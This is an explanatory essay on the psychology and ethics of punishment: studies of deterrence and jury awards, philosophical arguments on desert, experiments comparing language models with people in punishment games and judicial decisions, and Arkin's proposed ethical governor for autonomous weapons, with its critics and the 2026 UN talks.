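People who support punishment often say that it deters crime. The psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley and the legal scholar Paul Robinson (2002) tested whether that is why they punish. Someone who punishes according to desert needs to know how serious the wrong was and what excuses the offender has, whereas someone who punishes to deter needs to know how common the crime is and how often the police detect it. If an embezzler stands to gain $10,000 and investigators catch half of all embezzlers, a fine has to exceed $20,000 to make the crime unprofitable on average. It has to exceed $100,000 if they catch one in ten.

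In the first experiment, 336 people read descriptions of crimes and recommended punishments. The crimes varied in how serious they were, how common they were and how often the police detected them. The recommended punishments followed seriousness and hardly responded to the other two factors. In a later experiment with 351 people, participants said that they strongly favoured deterrence, but their sentences still depended on what the offender deserved.

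These sentences were not necessarily wrong, since a retributivist would deliberately ignore detection rates. But the participants' explanations were a poor guide to how they chose sentences. A language model trained on what people write about punishment may therefore learn a theory that many of them don't follow.

### The burned child and the defrauded bank

People are less reliable at turning a retributive intuition into an amount. In 1998 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and David Schkade and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reported an experiment with about 900 jury-eligible Texans. The participants largely agreed about how outrageous various corporate misdeeds were and, on a rating scale, how severely to punish them. They disagreed widely when they had to name a sum in dollars, because a feeling of outrage doesn't correspond to a particular sum.

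Sunstein, Kahneman, Schkade and Ritov (2002) found that people's penalties were coherent within one kind of case but incoherent across kinds. In an example that Kahneman later retold, a child suffers burns because a manufacturer did not make his pyjamas fire-resistant enough, and a bank loses $10 million through another bank's unscrupulous dealings. People who saw one case at a time awarded more to the bank, but those who saw both together awarded more to the child.

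To see why this is a problem, suppose one jury sees only the child's case and awards $1 million, while another sees only the bank's case and awards $2 million. A third jury sees both, keeps the bank's award at $2 million and raises the child's to $2.5 million. The child's award is now two and a half times as large, although the burns and the negligence are the same. Kahneman reported that awards for personal injuries more than doubled, on average, when people also saw a financial case. A juror who sees only one case compares it with others of its kind, and moderate burns are far from the worst injury a product can cause. She asks whether the fraud is worse than the child's injury only when she sees both cases.

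Legislators have a similar problem because they usually write penalties for one field at a time. Sunstein and colleagues pointed out that the maximum fine for a serious violation of American workplace safety rules was $7,000, while a violation of the Wild Bird Conservation Act could cost $25,000.

Such verdicts are inconsistent in the strict sense, because they change with something irrelevant to the case. A machine that scored every case on a single scale would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to decide where a burned child and a loss of $10 million belong on that scale, which is a moral question that better arithmetic can't settle. A language model doesn't start with such a scale either, and it is often given one case at a time, as a jury is.

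Legal training offers limited protection against irrelevant influences. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before suggesting a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a 9 suggested about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a 3. In a more famous study, Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) found that Israeli parole boards granted about 65 per cent of requests just after a food break and almost none just before the next. Critics replied that the cases were not in random order, because prisoners without a lawyer, who usually lose, tended to come last before a break. Hunger may therefore explain little of the decline.

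### Whether anyone deserves to suffer

Joshua Greene makes a debunking argument against retribution, as he did against the intuition that pushing the stranger off the footbridge is wrong. He thinks both are emotions to which philosophers have attached a theory. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, he explains the retributive emotion by its usefulness. Groups cooperate better when their members get angry at cheats and punish them, and anger works faster and more reliably than calculating deterrence. People therefore evolved the anger without the calculation. Greene argues that if this is why people want wrongdoers to suffer, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the feeling to also match an independent truth about what wrongdoers deserve.

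The vaccine case supports his account of where the judgement comes from. A company can't suffer, and a fine falls on shareholders, employees and customers, most of whom had no part in the wrong. Someone who started from a theory of desert would want to know who would pay. Participants who kept the fine in both versions probably didn't ask, which suggests that the feeling came before any theory.

But the experiments can't show that the retributive feeling is mistaken. Retributivists already say that desert doesn't depend on deterrence, so they would expect people to ignore detection rates. Evolution presumably also explains the concern for others' suffering that consequentialists rely on, so the argument from coincidence counts against that concern too. Greene needs a separate reason to trust that concern and not the retributive feeling.

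In 2004 Greene and the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen had argued from free will instead. They imagined that a group of scientists had arranged a man's genes and upbringing so that he would become a criminal. The man, Mr. Puppet, is sane and does what he wants, but many people feel that he is not fully to blame. Greene and Cohen say that every criminal's character comes from genes and surroundings he didn't choose, and that Mr. Puppet differs only because somebody planned his. If he doesn't deserve to suffer, they argue, nobody does, and the law should punish only to prevent harm. But someone who is confident that ordinary criminals are to blame could equally use the comparison to conclude that Mr. Puppet is too.

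P. F. Strawson gave a more sympathetic account of these feelings in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). If a stranger treads on a woman's hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but she resents only the contempt. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to people's good or ill will. They respond to reasons, so the woman stops resenting the stranger when she learns that somebody pushed him, and she wouldn't resent a toddler in the same way. The alternative is the objective attitude, in which one regards a person as something to manage, cure or train, as people sometimes regard someone who is severely ill. Strawson thought that nobody could take this attitude towards everyone all the time, and that a belief in determinism would not make it rational to try.

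Greene and Cohen accept that people will go on feeling resentment in daily life. They compare it to treating space as flat, which is harmless for most purposes but not for launching a spacecraft. They think criminal law is serious enough to need the accurate picture. This answers the objection that people can't help resenting one another, but not the objection that they would lose something if courts stopped holding anyone responsible. A court that sentenced people only by the danger they posed could lock up a man who had done nothing. He could fairly complain that the court had not treated him as someone able to answer for his own conduct. A machine without reactive attitudes such as resentment would need some other reason to treat him as responsible.

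Still, Strawson's account doesn't imply that offenders should suffer. A woman who resents a friend's betrayal may want an admission and an apology, and stop resenting him once she has them. Strawson connected indignation with a readiness to accept the offender's suffering, but a court can also express blame through a public finding of guilt and an order to repair the damage. In the vaccine case, it could condemn the company and compensate the family without setting a fine that ends production.

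The legal philosopher Michael Moore makes the most direct case for retribution. His essays in *Placing Blame* (1997) treat judgements about particular cases as evidence for a moral theory, much as observations are evidence for a scientific one. In one case, taken from *The Brothers Karamazov*, a general sets his hounds on a small boy for hurting one of the dogs. Most readers feel that the general deserves to suffer. Moore asks them to suppose that an offender is no longer dangerous and that punishing him would deter nobody. If they still think he should suffer, their judgement does not depend on prevention.

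Moore takes seriously the suspicion that such judgements come from spite. He responds by asking readers what they would think if they had committed the crime themselves. In 1977 Richard Herrin killed his girlfriend, Bonnie Garland, with a hammer while she slept. Moore expects that decent people who had done this would feel terrible guilt and think they deserved to suffer. Guilt is not malice, and he thinks it would be condescending to hold oneself to this standard but not other people.

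This is a good reply to the charge of spite, but guilt isn't reliable evidence either. Drivers who kill someone through no fault of their own often feel guilty. Guilty people also often want to make amends, which is different from wanting to suffer. Even if Moore's cases show that some people deserve punishment, they don't show how much. The awards for the burned child suggest that intuition can rank wrongs of one kind but can't supply a stable amount, so a retributivist judge needs some other way to set the scale of punishments.

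A machine that punished only to deter would take no account of what the offender deserves. That omission would matter if Moore is right, but if Greene is right, the machine would improve on nearly every human judge. The language models that researchers have tested don't fit this description well.

### What language models pay to punish

*Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by psychologists mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tested language models in a game about fairness. One player divides 30 points with a second player, who has to accept. The split is either equal or unfair, ranging from 16–14 to 20–10. An observer with 10 points then decides whether to punish the divider. To punish, she gives up between 0 and 9 points, and the divider's earnings fall to zero while the second player's stay the same. In the main study, each observer played 60 rounds, with new players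 every time.

The experiments compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 language-model agents over 796,100 decisions. The agents ran on only four models: GPT-3.5 and o3-mini from OpenAI, and V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Wu and colleagues created 1,017 agents from each model by giving it descriptions of the human participants' ages, genders and personality scores. o3-mini and R1 are reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer. People and agents rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, and how intensely, after seeing the division and again after deciding.

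| Group | Odds of punishing, relative to people | Correlation between unpleasant feeling and punishing | Factor that best predicted punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 0.19 | Unfairness (34%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.8 | 0.10 | Unfairness (54%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Unclear | 0.44 | Unfairness (37%) |
| o3-mini | 11.7 | 0.73 | Unpleasant feeling (43%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.9 | 0.62 | Unpleasant feeling (41%) |

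All four models punished more often than people did. If people punished in 40 per cent of some set of rounds, o3-mini's odds would mean punishing in about 89 per cent of them. (For DeepSeek-V3, Wu and colleagues print an odds ratio of 8.4, but the coefficient beside it implies a vastly larger number.)

People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as the price of punishing rose. The language-model agents mostly accepted equal divisions and punished nearly every unfair one, starting at 16 to 14. The price affected their decisions less, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more.

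To produce the last column of the table, Wu and colleagues trained a program to predict each decision, then estimated how much each factor contributed to the prediction. Cost contributed 31 per cent for people, almost as much as unfairness, and between 11 and 28 per cent for the models. When punishing was expensive, people's feelings had less influence on their decisions, while the feelings that the reasoning models reported had more influence on theirs.

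An impartial calculator would hardly ever punish in this game. Suppose the divider keeps 16 points and gives the second player 14, and the observer must give up 9 of her 10 points to punish. If she accepts the division, the three players have 16, 14 and 10 points, or 40 in total. If she punishes the divider, they have 0, 14 and 1, or 15. Punishing destroys 25 points, leaves the second player no better off and makes the outcome more unequal. It could be worthwhile only if it made other dividers fairer, and the observer had no reason to expect that in a series of rounds with unrelated players.

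Retributivists should not admire the agents either. A divider who kept 16 points and gave 14 took one point more than an equal share, and lost all 16 when punished. The game allowed no smaller penalty, so an observer who cared about proportion could reasonably overlook a 16–14 split and punish a 20–10 split. People came closer to this pattern than the agents did.

Wu and colleagues also ran the game without the questions about feelings, and both people and agents punished less. The questions increased punishment more in three of the models than in people, and about as much in o3-mini as in people. As a control, another group of people solved simple sums on the same grid instead of rating their feelings, and this did not make them punish more. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have emotion-like states that guide their decisions, and that the link between emotion and punishment is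 not merely a pattern from the training text.

That conclusion goes too far. They report the control with sums only for people. Once a model has written that it feels terrible, it predicts its decision from text that includes those words, and people who describe their outrage in writing often go on to act on it. So the experiment shows that words about feelings affect what the model does next, but not that anything like anger lies behind the words or that the pattern came from anywhere other than human writing.

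The models' indifference to cost is also hard to interpret. An agent loses nothing by giving up points, so it may have had no reason to save them. People had little at stake too, since the observer's 10 points were worth a tenth of a yuan. Each agent was also playing a described person, so its decisions may be guesses about how that person would behave. Wu and colleagues found that agents without these descriptions behaved less like the human participants.

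The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and current ones may behave differently. Wu and colleagues noticed that the two reasoning models were closer to people than the other two, and they compare this to a child growing up, but four models from two companies are thin evidence for that comparison. Even so, without instructions to be angry, the models punished more readily than people and with less regard for what the punishment achieved, which should surprise people who expect a machine to punish calmly and with the consequences in mind.

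### The student with the broken iPad

A judge's feelings about the victim can also affect a sentence. Jillian Jordan and Maryam Kouchaki (2021) found that people see someone as more moral after learning that another person has wronged her, although being wronged is not something she did. They called this the virtuous victim effect and suggested that it motivates people to help victims and punish offenders.

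In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested whether five general-purpose chat models that a court might use for advice rate a person's character more highly when she is a victim. In one version of the story, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, Ariana, who looks something up and returns it. In the other, Ariana breaks it. The models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point scales. In the human experiment that Liu used for comparison, people rated the victim 0.5 points higher than the non-victim. The models' increases averaged about 1.1 points, ranging from 0.5 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

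People think less of a victim of sexual assault if she had at first consented to intimacy. Liu reports no such penalty in the models, but the evidence is slight. Only two versions of ChatGPT answered both of the stories needed for the comparison, and the other models refused to answer at least one. Both versions gave the victim the maximum score of 9 in each story, so the limit of the scale could have hidden a difference.

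Liu also varied the prestige of an expert witness and of a company being sued. When the witness came from Yale instead of Ohio State, the models' ratings of how likely a death sentence was changed by 0.1 to 0.6 points out of 10, and people's ratings changed by 1.5 points. In a discrimination case, the models awarded 1.6 to 3 times as much compensation against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one, and people awarded about three times as much. In these respects most of the models were more impartial than people, though some only slightly.

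However, the answers varied widely when Liu repeated a question. The rated likelihood of a death sentence ranged from 3 to 9, and Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Liu used ten answers for each version and reports no significance tests for the individual comparisons, so chance may explain many of the smaller differences. She also didn't ask how severely to punish Ariana, so the ratings don't show whether a model that thinks too well of Lucia would recommend a harsher penalty.

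### A judge that follows precedent

In an experiment published in 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case, adapted from a real one at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They independently varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the precedent supported the lower court's decision or went against it. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the defendant's character had a large one. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, however, the judges discussed law and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

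Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated this experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of the 31 judges. GPT-4o responded strongly to the precedent and not to the defendant's character. Law students in the same experiment behaved much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, meaning a judge who applies legal rules and disregards everything else.

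Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and also told it to consider sympathy, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude wrote and they lightly edited. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. In Raiyan's donation experiments, by contrast, a sentence about doing the most good was enough to change how models treated Rokia.

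The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a further comparison that Posner described in a lecture in April 2026. The judges had to decide which state's or country's law applied to a dispute. They reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the governing rules consistently and without error. An error here means a departure from the law, which is a fair standard when the law gives a fixed rule. But some doctrines leave room for discretion, and two judges can then disagree without either making a mistake.

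Another 2026 study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, compared criminal sentences given by judges and language models. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, it used the judges' average as a conservative benchmark, and every model tested came closer to that average than the judges did. The study suggests that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately than people. But individual judges are easy to beat on this measure. If three judges give 2, 4 and 9 years, the average is 5 and they miss it by 2.7 years on average. A program that always answers 4 misses by only one year, even if it has learned only what a typical sentence looks like. Predictable sentences are valuable to defendants, whose punishment would otherwise depend on which judge they get. If judges are generally too harsh, though, a model that matches their average will consistently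 be too harsh as well.

### Mercy and favouritism

It is harder to say whether GPT-4o or the human judges decided the war crimes appeal better than to say which of them followed the law more closely. The columnist Jason Willick wrote that the result shows either how fallible judges are or how wise. Posner and Saran lean towards wisdom, writing that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results (quoted in Norton and Rapoport, *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, 2025). They add that GPT-4o decided as students do, and that few people would want students as judges.

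The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds. Experienced judges are presumably better than students at most of their work, such as assessing witnesses and running a trial, but they could still be worse at ignoring whether they like the defendant. Similarly, an experienced surgeon might be careless about a hygiene rule that a student follows exactly.

It is also doubtful that the judges were showing mercy. A merciful judge accepts that someone is guilty and has a reason for giving him less than the full penalty. The appeal in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment turned on a point of law, and whether a man's conduct meets the legal definition of a crime doesn't depend on how likeable he is. A judge who has a good reason for mercy can also state it and apply it to the next defendant. These judges wrote nothing about the defendant's character, so nobody could check whether they would treat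 a similar man the same way. If a judge is moved because a defendant reminds her of her brother, she is showing favouritism, and defendants who remind her of nobody are treated worse as a result.

Legally irrelevant facts can still be morally relevant. If a defendant is sympathetic because he regrets what he did, many retributivists would say that he deserves less punishment. A precedent can also be unjust, and a judge who always follows it repeats the injustice every time, like the judge who gave left-handed people no weight. The precedent in Spamann and Klöhn's study was weak, so the judges did not have to follow it. But to show the wisdom that Posner and Saran have in mind, they would have had to depart from it when it led to a bad result, and their decisions depended instead on who the defendant was.

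Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge in Missouri, describes another way to deal with bad law in her conversation with Rapoport. If the law and the evidence require a result she dislikes, she says, "I will hold my nose and do it." She may then add a footnote that explains her objection and urges the higher court to reconsider. The parties get the decision they could expect under the law, and the people with authority to change the law learn what is wrong with it. A model could in principle do this too, but it would have to recognise that the result was bad. GPT-4o tends to set sympathetic facts aside as irrelevant, which doesn't show whether it can recognise a bad result.

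Posner explains the model's formalism by saying that it has learned the "official story" of law, the reasoning that judges put in their opinions, without access to what moved them. This fits Spamann and Klöhn's finding well, because the judges' opinions left out the defendant's character, and a program that learned from thousands of such opinions would leave it out too. GPT-4o may therefore have decided the case the way judges write opinions. Other models behaved like indignant people in Wu and colleagues' game, where the prompt gave a model somebody's personality and asked how it felt. The influence of emotion on a model's answer seems to depend a good deal on the kind of text the situation calls for.

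Even if models come to decide well, Posner doesn't want them to settle cases in which the arguments on each side are about equally strong. In the lecture he said he would want "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." His reason is similar to Strawson's, since people can resent a judge's decision, demand that she explain it and hold her responsible if she can't. He doesn't suggest that a human's toss would be more just.

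## The robot soldier that was meant to behave better than humans

Soldiers often have seconds to decide whether to shoot someone, and they may be exhausted, frightened or grieving for a friend. Between 2007 and 2010 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that a robot could make this decision better. Routledge, which sells his book on the subject, quotes his hypothesis from the *New York Times* of 24 November 2008: "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can."

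He defined ethical behaviour as obeying the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered, and the rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders about when troops may fire. The robot had to obey these rules more reliably than human soldiers do, but he didn't claim that it would never make a mistake.

Arkin gave several reasons to expect robot soldiers to behave better than humans. A soldier who waits to see whether a stranger is armed may die, so he has a motive to shoot early. A robot can wait or move closer. It feels no anger about dead comrades and no wish for revenge. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect. In 1988, for example, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, although the ship's own instruments showed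 the plane climbing. Arkin added that a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes.

Arkin's point about waiting is the most convincing of these, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. A soldier who steers a robot from a distant base is in no danger either, so he can also wait. The point is a reason to take people off the battlefield, but it doesn't show that a machine should choose the targets.

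### What troops told the Army in 2006

Arkin took much of his evidence about human soldiers from the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), a survey of American troops in Iraq. According to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines took part. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants, either by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. Human Rights First, an advocacy group, listed some of the other answers:

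| Statement | Soldiers who agreed | Marines who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture is acceptable to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture is acceptable to gather information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |

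Published accounts of the survey differ on some figures. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (2011), Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues say that 44 per cent of the soldiers would report such a killing, not 55. In *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008), which covers the following year's survey, the Army acknowledged that nobody had validated the questions about ethics. Local officers and medical staff had also chosen who took part, mostly from combat units, so the percentages don't describe the whole force.

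A more serious limit of the survey as evidence for Arkin is that it doesn't show how often troops fired on people they should have spared, which is the decision he wanted to give to a robot. It does show that many troops had disturbing attitudes and that some kicked people or wrecked their belongings, but not how much of the misconduct came from anger. Warner and colleagues found that the amount and intensity of combat predicted misconduct best, and troops who see the most fighting also have the most to be angry about.

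General David Petraeus, who commanded the forces in Iraq, agreed with part of Arkin's diagnosis. Wood (2007), in *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*, quotes his letter telling troops not to let their emotions lead them into "hasty, illegal actions". To prevent this, he called for better leadership and a willingness to speak up about comrades.

The Army also tried training. Officers in one brigade spent 60 to 90 minutes showing their soldiers clips from war films such as *Platoon* and leading discussions about them. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share who admitted damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent. The training may not explain all of the change, because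 there was no untrained comparison group and soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted. Still, Arkin compared robots with how humans "currently" behave, and an hour or so of training may have changed that behaviour considerably.

### The ethical governor

The US Army Research Office gave Arkin $300,000 over three years, according to *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. He spent the first year asking soldiers, roboticists and policy makers what they thought of lethal robots, the second designing the system and the third building a prototype. The abstract of his technical report, reproduced in FoAM's *robot ethics*, lists four parts of the design. One suppresses unethical actions before the robot takes them, and another builds ethical limits into its ordinary behaviour. A third uses "affective functions", or stand-ins for emotions, to change the robot's behaviour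 after something has gone wrong. The fourth informs human operators of their responsibilities.

The first part is the ethical governor, which Arkin named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that controls the robot and the robot's weapons, and works in five steps:

1. The control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns information from the sensors and the mission plan into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". The sensors also supply a degree of certainty that the target is a fighter, which has to reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
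3. The governor checks the prohibitions, such as the rule against attacking hospitals. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
4. The governor checks the obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. If none of them requires the attack, the governor blocks it.
5. The governor estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and a release point that keep it within a limit. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

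With F for prohibitions, O for obligations, H for the estimated harm and L for the limit, the robot may fire only if

no F applies, at least one O applies, and H ≤ L.

The fourth step makes the robot more cautious than the law requires, because the law often permits soldiers to fire without obliging them to. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in the robot's memory between missions, and changing them takes special permission from two people. Commanders can add rules of engagement for each mission.

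Arkin told Weng, who interviewed him for the robotics website Robohub, that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". That is plausible for the rule about hospitals. The rule of proportionality is less explicit, because it forbids harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and doesn't say how much is excessive. (Whether rules can capture moral judgement in general comes up in a later section.)

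### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulation of an unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs, and its control software proposes an attack.

The sensors have identified the convoy as hostile and it is inside the permitted zone, so no prohibition rules out the attack itself. The orders to attack enemy convoys also create an obligation. The governor therefore next considers the harm to civilians. Someone has rated the convoy's military necessity as 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a table sets how much civilian harm each level allows. Level 1 allows none, level 2 allows a low amount, and level 5 allows even a high amount.

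The governor begins with the most effective weapon, the bomb, which has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy. It rejects one release point after another because the blast would damage the hospital or the flats. It then finds one where the blast would spare both buildings but might kill whoever is in the taxi. This is classed as low harm in the table, and the governor allows the attack.

The governor evaluates a weaker weapon only if it can't find an acceptable release point for the stronger one, so it never evaluates the Hellfires. In the simulation, each Hellfire has a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy and endangers civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. If the four missiles succeed or fail independently, firing all of them gives a chance of 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. A commander might well accept worse odds of destroying a low-priority convoy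 to spare the taxi, and the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons.

The team called the weapon figures and the table hypothetical, and a later version could search in a different order. But someone would still have to decide how many percentage points of military success a taxi driver's life is worth.

### Guilt as a number

The governor relies on a forecast of the harm, which can be wrong. Arkin therefore gave the robot simulated guilt, which he and Patrick Ulam described in 2009. It is a number that starts at zero and rises during a mission when an attack does more harm than the robot predicted. As the number passes a series of thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. If the number gets high enough, the robot can't fire anything until people have reviewed what happened.

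If the bomb in the convoy scenario killed a dozen passers-by whom the governor had not predicted, the robot might lose its second bomb and have to attack the next convoy with missiles or not at all. This seems a sensible safeguard, but it means that Arkin, who argued for removing emotion from the battlefield, ended up adding a substitute for guilt. He didn't think this was a contradiction, because he objected to fear and anger for their effects, and the effects of guilt tend to be better. But if emotions are judged by their effects, someone has to show which ones do more harm than good in war, rather than just point out that soldiers have emotions and robots do not.

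The number also leaves out much of what guilt does in people. If the governor had correctly predicted the taxi driver's death, the number would not have risen. A human pilot might feel terrible about a death the rules allowed and start to doubt the rules. A higher number makes the robot more cautious within its existing rules.

### Telling fighters from civilians

The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued in *Grounds for Discrimination* (2008) that no robot could reliably tell civilians from fighters, partly because sensors and software were too crude and partly because the law gives programmers little guidance. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as anyone who isn't a combatant, and soldiers have to apply this with common sense. They can't judge by weapons alone, since a farmer may carry a rifle to guard his goats and an unarmed fighter may be about to fetch one.

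Arkin's designs assume that this problem can be solved. In the convoy scenario, the governor is simply given the information "target identified", so the simulation doesn't test how often such identifications would be correct. In response to the objection, Arkin argued that sensors would improve, that the robot could hold fire when it wasn't certain enough, and that it should at first do only narrow jobs, such as finding snipers, where few civilians are present.

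A threshold helps only if the robot's reported certainty is accurate. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 people in a village are fighters, and that a robot classifies both fighters and civilians correctly 95 per cent of the time. On average, it will label 9.5 fighters and 49.5 civilians as fighters, so only about one in six of the people it labels as fighters will be fighters. If it reported 95 per cent certainty for each of them, it would pass a strict threshold and be wrong most of the time. To avoid this, it needs a rough estimate of how common fighters are in that village on that day, and the enemy has good reason to mislead it.

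Software has become far better at recognising people and objects since Sharkey wrote, which weakens the first part of his objection. The second part is about noticing what matters, and recognising a rifle isn't enough to work out why a man is carrying it. Soldiers also get this wrong, and Arkin could fairly say that the robot only has to get it wrong less often than they do.

### Who answers for the robot

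The philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection in *Killer Robots* (2007) is different and would apply even to a robot that rarely made mistakes. He describes an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and asks who is to blame. If the programmers warned the army that the weapon might choose the wrong targets, it seems unfair to blame them. The commander didn't order this attack and couldn't predict it. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

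Arkin answered with the part of his design that advises operators. Before a mission, it requires a named person to accept responsibility explicitly, and it records the rules that allowed each attack. Anyone who overrides the governor also accepts responsibility for doing so.

Signing for a weapon isn't enough to make an officer fairly to blame for what it does, since an officer could sign for a weapon whose behaviour nobody understands. But Sparrow's responsibility gap seems smaller than he thinks. If the commander knew that the weapon sometimes attacks people who surrender, we can blame him for using it, as we would blame someone who laid mines near a school without intending to kill any particular child. The gap remains when nobody could have foreseen the failure, but people also cause deaths in war that are nobody's fault.

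In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow adds that a soldier owes some recognition even to the enemies he kills. He takes this from Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre*, which holds that hostile treatment of a person must still be directed at him as a person. A robot can't recognise anyone in this way. Landmines and long-range missiles don't involve much recognition either, and Sparrow admits that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. Arkin has put more weight on civilians. If a robot would kill fewer of them, it's hard to tell a family that their child should face a higher risk so that a human does the killing.

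### Orders that soldiers refuse

Emotions can also prevent war crimes. In March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Some of the men refused to take part. The helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saved lives because he was angry. He landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked.

Arkin also wanted his robot to refuse unlawful orders. A working governor would have blocked the killings at My Lai, since no rule permits an attack on unarmed villagers, and a robot wouldn't go along out of loyalty or fear of a court martial. This is a good argument for crimes that break an army's own rules, but it's much weaker when the people who control the rules want the crime. A government that orders human soldiers to fire on a crowd depends on thousands of people, any of whom may refuse. If robots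 replaced them, two officials with the right keys could remove the prohibition from every machine. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, warned that such robots would suit dictators for this reason.

Emotion also sometimes makes soldiers more merciful than the law requires. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire, because a man in that state seemed to him a fellow creature. The law would have allowed the shot. If the rules of engagement had required attacks on enemy soldiers, Arkin's governor would have let the robot fire, because no prohibition protects a soldier for having his trousers down.

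### What would test the claim

Arkin's simulations showed that the governor follows its rules when it receives accurate information, but they didn't compare it with people. A fair test would put robots, trained soldiers and remote operators through the same situations, with actors playing civilians, disguised fighters and people trying to surrender. Testers would have to count the lawful attacks each group failed to make as well as the unlawful ones it made, because a robot could avoid unlawful attacks by never firing.

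The test would also have to be large. If soldiers make an unlawful attack in one of every 1,000 such decisions, a robot would have to make about 3,000 decisions without an unlawful attack before testers could be 95 per cent confident that it does better. Even then, the result would hold only for situations like those in the test, and a real enemy would look for situations the test didn't cover.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison from the field. Armies may have relevant records, since campaigners quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) cite growing reports that forces are already testing and deploying autonomous weapons. Until someone publishes those records, Arkin's claim remains a hypothesis, as he described it. He later called for a moratorium on these weapons until researchers had settled such questions, though he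 opposed an outright ban.

### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. In a 2018 paper for these talks, the United States argued that more autonomy could reduce harm to civilians, much as Arkin had. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 states had joined the consensus, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*.

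A review conference in Geneva then considered the text and ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts instead have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. More than 100 states had wanted a treaty, but the conference decides by consensus. According to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*, Russia obstructed stricter limits and the United States did not support binding rules.

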